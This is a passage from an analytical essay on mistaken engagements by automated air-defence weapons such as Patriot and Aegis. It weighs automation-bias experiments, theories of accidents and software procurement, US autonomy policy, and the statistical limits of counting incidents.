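Bode and Watts examined five incidents: the Vincennes, Malaysia Airlines 17, Ukraine International 752 and the two Patriot shootdowns. They chose the three airliner cases because these were arguably the most prominent air defence disasters and had received the most analysis, and Patriot partly because several countries had used it in combat. This is a sensible way to find well-documented cases, but it leaves out all guns, as well as weapons that pursued the wrong object after launch.

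All five of their incidents have the code for pressure, and four have the code for the air picture. None has a mechanical fault or an unsafe firing arc. Their conclusion that the central problem is how people and machines work together fits these five incidents well, but it fits Lohatlha badly and has little bearing on a missile that nobody is supervising any more.

Bode and Watts also suggest that their cases are representative of Siberia Airlines 1812 and of Korean Air Lines 007, an airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983. This seems wrong for both, because the S-200 crew did not misidentify the Siberia Airlines plane, and a pilot in a cockpit shot down the Korean one.

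Ding had a different purpose, which was to test whether accidents go back to the way the armed forces buy and develop software. The study has four cases, all American, because Ding needed interviews and archives:

- The Vincennes.
- The Patriot incidents of 2003, which Ding treats as one case because any flaw in the software's development would be common to all of them.
- The destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, after trouble with its navigation software.
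- The 2021 evacuation of Kabul, in which planning software developed with more feedback from its users worked well.

Only the first two cases involve mistaken engagements. Ding picked the three accidents because other theories already seemed to explain them, which makes them a harder test for a new one. The Kabul case provides a comparison with software that performed well, which none of the 20 cases here can provide. However, anyone who looks for software problems in the years before an accident is likely to find some. Three of the four entries for "known software fault" come from Ding's cases, so the count depends heavily on which cases researchers have examined for such faults.

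The two studies count Patriot's record differently. Bode and Watts give two friendly-fire incidents in 11 engagements, and Ding gives three in 12. The extra one is presumably the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot never fired, since nine ballistic missiles and the other two jets make 11. Ding also considers IFF central to all three incidents, but the table codes it only for the Tornado because nobody has published the state of the F/A-18's transponder.

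The sources also differ on basic facts. Ding and *Incident 444*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harm involving AI, give different dates for the hit on the Tornado. Both can be right, because it happened late on 22 March GMT, which was early on 23 March in Kuwait. Bode and Watts give 24 March, which is wrong in either time zone. The AI Incident Database also assigns the battery to the US Air Force, although the Army operates Patriot.

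The database records causes less precisely than dates. An automatic classifier filed the incident under "lack of capability or robustness" and entered "AI" as the main cause. That entry has some basis, since Patriot's computer did mislabel the jet. But the form allows only one main cause, and the entry leaves out the silent transponder, the missing data link and the crew's training.

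## Why did the people in charge not catch the error?

In 16 of the 20 cases, a person ordered the shot or launched the weapon, so that person had a formal chance to prevent the mistake. For homing weapons, that chance came too early to be much use. The air defence crews' mistakes are harder to explain, because the crews had screens, some time and the power to hold fire, and a few had access to the correct information.

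Automation bias is the best known of several explanations from research on people who supervise machines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission when they accepted the computer's label. Errors of omission are the bigger danger in supervised mode, where the weapon fires unless somebody objects.

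The opposite mistake is under-trust, or ignoring a machine that is right. The usual example is the Vincennes, whose crew reported that Iran Air 655 was descending while Aegis showed it climbing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. There is also no sign that anyone read the correct altitude and disbelieved it. If the sailors who reported a descent thought they were already repeating Aegis's data, telling them to trust it more would not have helped much.

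People who watch a machine do a job also tend to lose situational awareness, their grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. The officer near Karbala who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" apparently did not realise that the batteries were in automatic mode, and so had lost track of what the weapon was about to do.

Finally, people interpret new data to fit what they already expect. A Revolutionary Guards commander quoted by Bode and Watts said the air defence network had repeatedly warned the launcher crew near Tehran of incoming cruise missiles. The crew then mistook a climbing airliner for a cruise missile.

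These explanations are hard to separate after an accident. Automation bias may have led the Patriot soldiers to shoot down the Tornado, but they were also three days into a war and expecting missiles, so they might have believed a human colleague who gave the aircraft the same label. Experiments can separate the two explanations because researchers can vary who gives the advice and keep everything else the same.

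### What the experiments measured

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with seven or ten seconds to look and some features partly or completely hidden.

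In most rounds, participants then received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers told them it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

They changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on people's knowledge and experience of AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, the rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident about what AI can do. People who got every practice round right also changed their answers less often after AI advice (18% of the time) than those who got none right (more than 25%).

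I would not put much weight on the exact shape of that curve. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale that runs to about 0.9, so the fall to 16% depends on relatively few people. The percentages also measure how often participants changed their answers, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a well-tested machine.

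For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could still check the answer themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
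| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the better measure of automation bias because it includes only trials in which the advice was wrong. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

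The last row probably doesn't show that both groups often distrusted a machine that was right, because the study seems to have included trials in which the AI simply agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should be about 524 trials including those agreements, and the study analysed 516. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is decent evidence about automation bias but provides very little evidence about under-trust.

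It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training against automation bias could be effective. But the researchers did not compare cadets with and without such training, and the cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, so they needed advice less. The adjusted estimate accounts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The civilians also did the task three years before the cadets, when people had less experience of AI tools.

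The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). This is sensible, but it only protects people if the description is accurate. Before the 2003 war, the Army taught Patriot crews that they could trust their system, and a crew that reasoned like these cadets would have done so.

Conditions in a real battery are probably harder than those the cadets faced in a survey of about 12 minutes, which could not test errors of omission. The advice in the survey was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so a computer that has been right for months may be much harder to doubt. Experience does not always help either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study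 in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

### Hawley's argument about crews

Hawley, the Army psychologist, concluded from long experience with Patriot that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A person sits at the console and may have to approve each shot, but adds nothing to the computer's decision.

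Hawley traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode, which took its engagement logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few other objects fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where tracks are more ambiguous. But in automatic mode, its operators have few ways to influence an engagement beyond stopping it.

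To catch an error, operators must stay alert for long periods when nothing happens, then recognise the rare track that the computer has got wrong. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, people are very poor at this work, and it takes more expertise than operating a weapon by hand because they have to understand both the air battle and the software.

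Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made Army commanders confident in its automatic mode, and they then cut training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. Training relied on rote drills, which did not prepare soldiers for unusual situations. The software also handled unusual situations poorly, so the crew was likely to fail in the same cases where the computer needed correcting.

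Hawley had warned of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. According to Hawley, a member of the Army's investigating team later said that the paper "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in 2003. Hawley also admits that researchers in this field can predict the kinds of errors people will make but not when or how often. Events after the war support his warning better than this anecdote does. The Army added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the computer's labels. But it did not make the training much longer, and as of 2017 the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

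Hawley's argument is too strong if taken literally. The officers of the southern Patriot battery had orders to fire at the second F/A-18 on 2 April, but they examined its flight data and held fire, even though they had presumably had much the same training as everyone else. The argument also doesn't fit the Vincennes, because a crew that added nothing would have passed on the correct altitude from Aegis, and its crew replaced it with a false one. Hawley's account is convincing for Patriot in 2003, but less so as a general law about automated weapons.

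More training may not be enough. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such systems, and calls reliable supervision of a complex system "an unreasonable performance expectation". Having crews intervene in everything would also be unsafe, because a crew that trusted the system too little could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once.

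### Is the operator's role an empty one?

Bode and Watts take that doubt further. Responding to a campaign for a treaty that would require "meaningful human control" over weapons, they argue that human control of air defence has already become meaningless in some situations. They examined 28 air defence systems and found that armed forces had handed tasks to the computer one by one, until the operator's role was very small and very difficult.

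Bode and Watts's argument depends partly on speed. A Tor launcher can reportedly fire within eight seconds of identifying a target, and the crew near Tehran is said to have had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw. In that time, an operator can hardly work out how the computer reached its result, let alone look for evidence against it. The operator's approval then provides legal and moral cover for a decision that the machine has in effect already made. Better training would help, but Bode and Watts do not think it would solve the problem.

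Bode and Watts also object to "human error" as an explanation. Three days after Iran shot down flight 752, its foreign minister blamed "human error at time of crisis caused by U.S. adventurism". They argue that snap decisions are a normal part of operating these weapons, and that blaming the person who made one draws attention away from the people who designed the system and decided how to use it.

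Lack of time explains some cases much better than others. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes had almost four minutes, and reading the airliner's altitude from a panel would have taken a few seconds. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but they also had no independent way to check the computer's label, which seems to have mattered at least as much.

The objection to blaming "human error" is stronger. On the Vincennes, for example, Aegis worked as designed, but its displays made the crew's mistakes easier to make. Blaming the equipment can be just as convenient, though, as when President Putin referred to "technical malfunctions" after the Grozny shootdown. In both Iran and Russia, the official explanation drew attention away from the senior people who had left the airspace open.

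The main objection to Bode and Watts is that crews have sometimes judged correctly. The southern battery's crew did, and so did the captain of the Sides, who judged Iran Air 655 harmless, and the forward Patriot battery's crew, who did not fire when 15 false missiles appeared on their radar the day after the F/A-18's loss. None of them simply approved what the system or their superiors told them. But each had an advantage. The Sides was not in a gunfight, the southern battery had more time, and the forward battery's crew had just learned that the system could be badly wrong. Since Bode and Watts claim only that control is meaningless in some situations, these cases limit their argument more than they refute it.

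### Do Patriot and Aegis crews make different mistakes?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute much of the difference between Patriot and Aegis crews to the organisations that train them. The two systems can do nearly the same things. Both can identify tracks automatically and recommend targets, and in their most automatic settings both can fire unless a person stops them.

The Army and Navy used automatic functions differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and training encouraged crews to rely on it. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that IFF equipment may not be working properly and tells sailors to have as many other units as possible check a doubtful contact. The researchers describe the Army's approach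 as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human.

The comparison doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safe, since the Vincennes crew had correct data and still shot down an airliner. The Navy manual can't show what that crew had learned, because it appeared three years after the disaster and may even have been a response to it. The two services also had different reasons for their choices. Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave people very little time to react.

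The Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet in December 2024, a month after this analysis appeared. The case fits the analysis well in one respect, because people made the wrong identification, whereas the Patriot crews had accepted a false label from the computer.

The contrast also does not hold in another respect. The Navy supposedly favours human judgement, but the Gettysburg's watch team came close to an error of omission. They made the identification themselves but relied on automated equipment for the evidence. They did not know that the ship's IFF was faulty, and when it showed no friendly reply they did not find out why. A crew with the scepticism that the 1991 manual recommends should have doubted the missing replies and asked other units about the contacts.

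The manual also contains a more dangerous instruction: if time is short and the correct IFF reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". It is unclear whether the Navy still taught this in 2024, but a crew that followed it with broken IFF equipment could easily have fired at the same two jets.

The broader claim that organisations shape their crews' mistakes is better supported than the contrast between the Army and the Navy. The news article *Five minutes of chaos* describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the Gettysburg shootdown, and its account is much like Hawley's criticism of the Army before 2003. The Navy's written preference for human judgement did little to help a watch team that had hardly practised with its strike group and did not know which of its instruments to doubt.

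## Can such accidents be prevented?

Better training might have saved the jet that the Gettysburg shot down, but researchers disagree about how many such accidents any remedy can prevent. Normal accident theory holds that complicated, fast-moving systems will sometimes fail whatever people do, while high reliability theory holds that training and culture can make failures rare. Ding's *Machine Failing* traces many accidents to the way armed forces buy software, years before the weapons are used.

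### Three theories

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It applies to systems that are complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows so quickly from the last that people have little time to intervene. When a system has both properties, small faults can combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

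Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. Complex problems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling needs central control, and an organisation can't fully have both.

Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons and concludes that testing and training can reduce accidents but never eliminate them. That is surely right, but the theory doesn't establish how low the risk can go. A weapon with a one in 10,000 chance of a serious failure each day has a 63% chance of at least one in 27 years. If the daily chance is one in a million, the chance over the same period is 1%, although failure is inevitable in both cases given enough time.

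High reliability theory comes from studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as the crews of the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Researchers credit these organisations' habits of deferring to whoever knows most about a problem, studying small failures, and moving authority up or down as the situation requires. A crew with these habits should avoid accidents that a worse-prepared crew has with the same equipment. The Gettysburg shootdown fits the theory, since faults in Aegis were widespread but the ship's crew had barely trained with its strike group.

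Ding points out that many of these studies looked at operations outside combat, where safety did not have to compete with other goals. A cruiser under missile attack cannot suspend its air defence while the crew identifies a doubtful contact. The theory is also hard to disprove, because after any accident its supporters can say that the organisation was not truly reliable.

Ding's own theory is that the "waterfall" method of developing software makes such accidents more likely. The contractor first writes a full specification, then designs, builds and tests the product in that order. Soldiers and sailors mostly try it near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. The likely results are confusing displays, hazards that developers miss because they don't know how crews will use the system, and known faults that nobody fixes.

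In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The longer the Patriot's computer ran, the less accurate its timekeeping became. After about 100 hours the error was a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

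### How good is Ding's evidence?

Aegis engineers at RCA wrote the system's requirements and sent them to the Navy. Matt Jaffe, the engineer who wanted a display of how fast aircraft were climbing or descending, recalls that the Navy responded with one meeting of a few hours. Jaffe was one of the few people on the project who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. Ding also argues that the developers should have foreseen the danger of changing track numbers automatically, and should at least have made the console alert the crew when a number changed.

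The official report on the Vincennes mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. In Ding's view, boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining the design process because their officers don't want to implicate senior procurement officials.

This is good evidence that sailors had little influence on the design of Aegis, but weaker evidence that more influence would have saved Iran Air 655. Ding thinks even a very well-trained crew could have struggled with Aegis data in combat, but the airliner's altitude was on a panel in front of the air-warfare officer, who did not look at it. Training people to check a report before passing it on might alone have prevented the shootdown.

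The Patriot evidence is stronger. Government auditors found that the Army had gone ahead with production in earlier rounds of development even though tests had identified major problems. Hawley told Ding that one early control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for the panel and fielded it anyway.

Most importantly, operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct the fault or include it in operators' training. The failure to correct it supports Ding, but the failure to train operators about it supports high reliability theory at least as well. Rewriting the software might have taken years, but warning the crews would have been quick and cheap.

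Ding concedes that the F/A-18's loss fits normal accident theory better. In this account, Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft produced false missile tracks, which developers could hardly have predicted. Ding may concede too much, because Patriot crews had seen false missiles before the invasion and nobody had solved the problem.

Ding's example of a success is the planning software for the Kabul evacuation, developed by Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit. When the number of flights overloaded the program, engineers made several repairs within 12 hours, and the operation eventually totaled 2,627 flights. Close contact with users clearly helped the engineers work quickly. But the program did not control a weapon, and the enemy was not trying to deceive it, so its success is little help in estimating how often a better-developed Patriot would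 misidentify a jet.

### Did the repairs work?

The theories also differ in what they predict will happen after an accident. If Perrow is right, new safeguards will sometimes interact with the old equipment and cause new accidents. High reliability theory predicts that improvements will last as long as the organisation keeps up its training. On Ding's theory, repairs will remove particular faults, but the same development process will keep producing others.

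| Accident | What changed | Was the effect measured? | Did the fault return? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Research on decisions under stress, team training, prototype displays | In simulators | In part: in 2024 another crew failed to correct its captain's false picture |
| Patriot, 2003 | Launchers on standby; later, new software, displays, training and IFF | In some tests | Yes: another shootdown within two weeks, and similar mistakes in tests as late as 2017 |
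| Gettysburg, 2024 | More than $55 million of Aegis repairs, 15 training initiatives | No published results | Too early to tell |

After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Psychologists studied how teams in a combat information center share information, and developed training and experimental displays. Simulator trials suggested that both helped officers keep track of events. It is less clear how many of the displays reached ships, or whether they made crews less likely to fire on an airliner.

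No American warship is publicly known to have shot down an airliner since 1988, which is encouraging, although few have fought gunboats beneath a civilian air route in that time. The teamwork problem did recur, aboard the Gettysburg. According to TWZ, the Navy's investigators wrote that the captain had lost track of the situation and that the team "was unable to help him regain it". Preventing this was one of the main purposes of the research programme, so its lessons had either been forgotten or never reached that crew.

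The first fix for Patriot, keeping the launchers on standby, failed within two weeks. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18's loss is right, the loss is probably the best example of a normal accident among the 20 cases, because the safeguard became part of the cause. Even so, a short briefing on what switching the launchers to "ready" would do in automatic mode could have prevented it.

*Machine Failing* reports that the military later upgraded Patriot's software and adjusted its displays, but left the way it bought such systems largely unchanged. Hawley saw mistakes in tests as late as 2017, which suggests that the changes to training had a limited effect. No American Patriot battery is publicly confirmed to have shot down a friendly aircraft since 2003, though for most of that time these batteries had few targets of any kind.

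The US military also replaced Mode 4, the encrypted IFF mode that performed badly in 2003, with a more secure one called Mode 5. But sailors on the Gettysburg reported, among other faults, that the ship's equipment did not display Mode 5 replies, and the new mode can't protect a pilot if the person deciding whether to fire doesn't see the reply.

At a December 2025 briefing on the repairs made after the Gettysburg shootdown, Navy officials told reporters, including TWZ, how much the Navy had spent on Aegis and how many training initiatives it had started. Those figures don't show whether the repairs or training worked. The Navy could check the software repairs fairly quickly by comparing the current number of IFF failures per ship per day with the 11 a day reported on the Gettysburg. It could test the training by adding friendly jets with broken IFF to its exercises and counting how many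 the crews "shot down".

One official praised contractors for correcting Aegis software rapidly over the previous two years. Ding notes that the Navy is moving Aegis towards continuous development, the remedy that follows from Ding's theory. This change could make Aegis a fair test of the theory if the Navy publishes the fault rates.

### The price of caution

Better information can reduce both mistaken engagements and missed attacks. A stricter rule for firing can reduce mistaken engagements, but it makes missed attacks more likely, because a crew that waits for more evidence will also wait when the attack is real.

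On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet approached the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and its aircraft often flew there to attack ships trading with Iran. The Stark's crew tracked the jet but did not fire, and left the ship's Phalanx gun on standby. The jet fired two Exocet missiles, which hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The crew's orders had allowed them to defend themselves, so the case illustrates the danger of assuming that an aircraft is harmless more than that of a strict rule about when to fire.

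The Navy then made clear to captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Less than 14 months later, in the same waters, the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655. The new guidance made captains more likely to fire, though it did not make that disaster inevitable.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence a crew should want before firing. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching aircraft is about to attack, *F* the number of people who will die if the crew shoots down a harmless aircraft, and *S* the number who will die if the crew lets a real attacker through. On average, firing leads to (1 − *p*) × *F* deaths and holding fire leads to *p* × *S*. Firing therefore leads to fewer deaths when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *S*).

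With the Stark's 37 deaths as *S* and Iran Air 655's 290 as *F*, the crew should fire only if it is at least 89% sure that the aircraft is attacking. If the only harmless aircraft it could be is a two-seat jet, the threshold is only 5%. A crew near a civilian air route therefore needs much stronger evidence than one in an area where only military aircraft fly. Commanders also have to consider the loss of the ship, and they may accept more risk to sailors than to passengers. Estimating *p* is harder than setting the threshold, and the crew of the Vincennes got it badly wrong.

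The attack on Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, may look like another case of excessive caution. A drone hit the base on 28 January 2024 and killed three soldiers. The next day, Baldor and Madhani (2024) reported a preliminary account from anonymous officials in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*. According to the officials, troops made no effort to shoot down the attacking drone because an American drone was returning at the same time.

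Later findings make this a poor example. Army investigators found that radar had picked up an unknown object four minutes before the explosion and that nobody had assessed it as a threat, according to the Iran Times. The Spokesman-Review had earlier reported that the base had no weapons that could destroy a drone, only electronic systems to disable it or throw it off course, and officials then believed that the drone had flown too low for radar to detect.

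Stars and Stripes (2025) adds that four months earlier the Army's regional headquarters had denied a request for a system that could shoot down drones. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. A looser firing rule would not have helped the base, which had no weapon to shoot down the drone. A warning to take cover might have saved lives and would have done little harm if the drone had turned out to be American.

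### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. These limits help even when the software misidentifies objects, because a drone that searches one field for ten minutes has fewer chances to find a wrong target than one that searches a district all day.

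The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum standards of risk and reliability, but it does not set a maximum rate of mistakes. Testing alone can't easily establish a very low rate. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent, realistic tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake, and few armed forces can afford to fire that many missiles.

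Once a weapon is in use, the armed forces must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. This rule would have fit Patriot's situation in 2003, when crews trained for heavy missile attacks were operating among thousands of friendly aircraft. Senior officials must also re-approve an autonomous weapon that has changed substantially. But supervised weapons that defend ships and bases, the kinds involved in many of the known accidents, are exempt from that review, so preventing accidents with them depends largely on the armed forces noticing the changes themselves.

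These requirements may not last. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the updated directive shortened testing or limited human judgement.

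The Senate committee's draft defence bill would put the existing review process into law. It would also require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of target. Investigators badly needed such records after the loss of the F/A-18, because the battalion's recorders were broken. However, the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would check the weapons' performance.

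### One fault in many weapons

Scharre argues that the harm a failing weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it takes a person to step in. An operator who must approve each shot can refuse the second after seeing the first go wrong, but an autonomous weapon may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons with the same software may have the same fault, so a large number could attack the wrong targets before anyone understands what is happening.

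Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of attacking its own side on a mission. If the drones fail independently, an average of one per mission will do so, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in ten million. If they instead share a flaw that certain conditions trigger on 1% of missions, the average is still one drone per mission, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 will attack their own side. Tests of single drones could give the same error rate in both cases, so they would not reveal the difference.

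There is no documented case of many autonomous weapons failing together in this way. Such weapons generally did not exist when Scharre made the argument in 2016, so he based it on reasoning about complex systems rather than a record of accidents. The closest evidence comes from faults shared by weapons under human control, such as the Gettysburg's IFF problem, which existed across the fleet, and the false missiles on Patriot screens in both Kuwait and Jordan.

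The Patriot cases also partly support Scharre's view that people are a safeguard. If the forward battery had been firing automatically when 15 false missiles appeared on its radar, it might have launched at many of them. But several people can make the same mistake. According to the official account, two batteries and the command post all took the F/A-18 for a missile.

Commanders can limit this risk by sending a few weapons first and checking what they hit before launching the rest. This doesn't work with drones that send nothing back, like those in the reported test near Bakhmut. Human approval may also become less useful as one person takes charge of more weapons. Tan writes that the American company Anduril markets teams of drones under "a single human operator", although its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. If 20 drones each found a target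 in the same minute, that operator would have three seconds to judge each target.

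## What can a table of failures prove?

The 20 cases are good evidence that certain mistakes happen and, where investigators were thorough, of how they happen. But they can't show how often automated weapons hit the wrong target, or whether people would do better without the automation. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many times a mistake could have happened. Armed forces rarely publish this number and may not even collect it, because on most of those occasions a crew watched a friendly aircraft fly past without incident.

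### Why ten failures don't give a failure rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 friendly flights and ten hostile missiles come within range of an air defence system. Its computer mislabels 0.1% of the friendly flights as missiles and correctly labels 90% of the real ones.

| | Total | Labelled as missiles | Not labelled as missiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly flights | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |
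| Hostile missiles | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| All objects | 10,010 | 19 | 9,991 |

Friendly aircraft set off ten of the 19 alarms, or 53%. A crew that fired at every alarm would hit friends more often than enemies, even though the computer mislabels only one friendly flight in 1,000. A crew deciding whether to fire at an alarm needs to know the 53%, but the one in 1,000 matters more to a pilot planning a route past the battery.

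If the crew did fire at every alarm, somebody who collected only the failures would have ten incidents and could not calculate either figure from them. Suppose another system mislabelled two friendly flights out of 200. It would add only two incidents to the collection and look five times safer, although its error rate of 1% is ten times as high. Patriot shot down the wrong aircraft in two of the 20 cases and the Tor-M1 did so in one, but this comparison means very little because nobody has published how many friendly and civilian aircraft each system has tracked without incident.

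Missing denominators also weaken conclusions about causes. Crews fired under pressure in nine of the 20 cases, or 45%. To find out whether pressure makes mistakes more likely, one also has to know how common it is when crews fire at the right target. Let *s* be the share of mistakes that happen under pressure and *q* the share of all engagements that do. The risk of a mistake under pressure, divided by the risk without it, is then *s*(1 − *q*) / *q*(1 − *s*). With *s* at 45%, the answer depends entirely on *q*:

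| Share of all engagements under pressure (invented) | Risk under pressure, compared with the risk without it |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | About seven times as high |
| 45% | The same |
| 90% | About one-eleventh as high |

In a war, most crews who fire expect an attack, so the true share is probably high. The count of nine is therefore compatible with pressure making no difference. Reconstructing individual cases gives better evidence that pressure matters than counting them does. For example, the Patriot crew had only one minute to judge the Tornado.

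### Patriot's record in 2003

For Patriot in the Iraq war, unusually, the denominators are public. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and two firings at coalition aircraft. Two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, therefore hit friends. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the same counts for American units and reports that this "unacceptable" rate led an Army general to ask for a study of the crews' performance. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

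The same two shootdowns give very different rates when divided by other totals. The Defense Science Board put the number of coalition flights at 41,000 and estimated that 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

| Divided by | Total | Share that ended with a friendly jet shot down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagements | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 0.005%, or one in 20,500 |
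| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | Millions | About 0.0001% or less |

The middle figure probably understates the danger to pilots who flew near a Patriot battery, because many of the 41,000 flights may never have come near one. The 18% may overstate the danger, because it depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine and still shot down two friendly jets, the share would have been 2%, but coalition pilots would have been no safer.

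Eleven engagements are also very few. If they were a random sample of what Patriot does in such conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 2% to 52%. They weren't really a random sample, since commanders changed the procedures after the Tornado's loss. It's also unclear whether to count engagements or volleys. The title of one briefing to the board, "Overview of Patriot Volleys 2-15", suggests that crews fired at least 15 volleys. If each friendly jet drew one volley, the share by volleys would be 13% or less.

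### How much does a clean record prove?

A weapon may have no known failures because it is safe or because people have not used it enough to reveal one. Three hundred tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 1% on a weapon's failure rate. If a weapon fails at a rate *p* and each use is independent, the chance of no failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 uses, that chance is 0.049, or about one in 20, the conventional threshold for rejecting a rate.

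A failure rate of 0.5% would produce the same clean record 22% of the time, so it remains quite plausible. As a rough rule, *n* uses without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*.

Rare mistakes are even easier to miss. If friendly flights in an exercise had faced the same risk as those in Iraq, one in 20,500, an exercise with 300 flights would have ended without a shootdown more than 98% of the time. Uses without incident are also weak evidence if they took place in easier conditions. A ship's gun could stay in supervised mode for months on an empty ocean without its crew learning how it behaves around friendly aircraft.

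### Which mistakes become public?

Even the list of failures is incomplete, and the missing failures probably differ from the known ones. A government can't easily hide the loss of an airliner, because another country's citizens are usually on board and journalists can often reach the wreckage. It can much more easily hide that one of its missiles hit one of its own drones. The comparison therefore probably overrepresents airliners and underrepresents mistakes that killed nobody.

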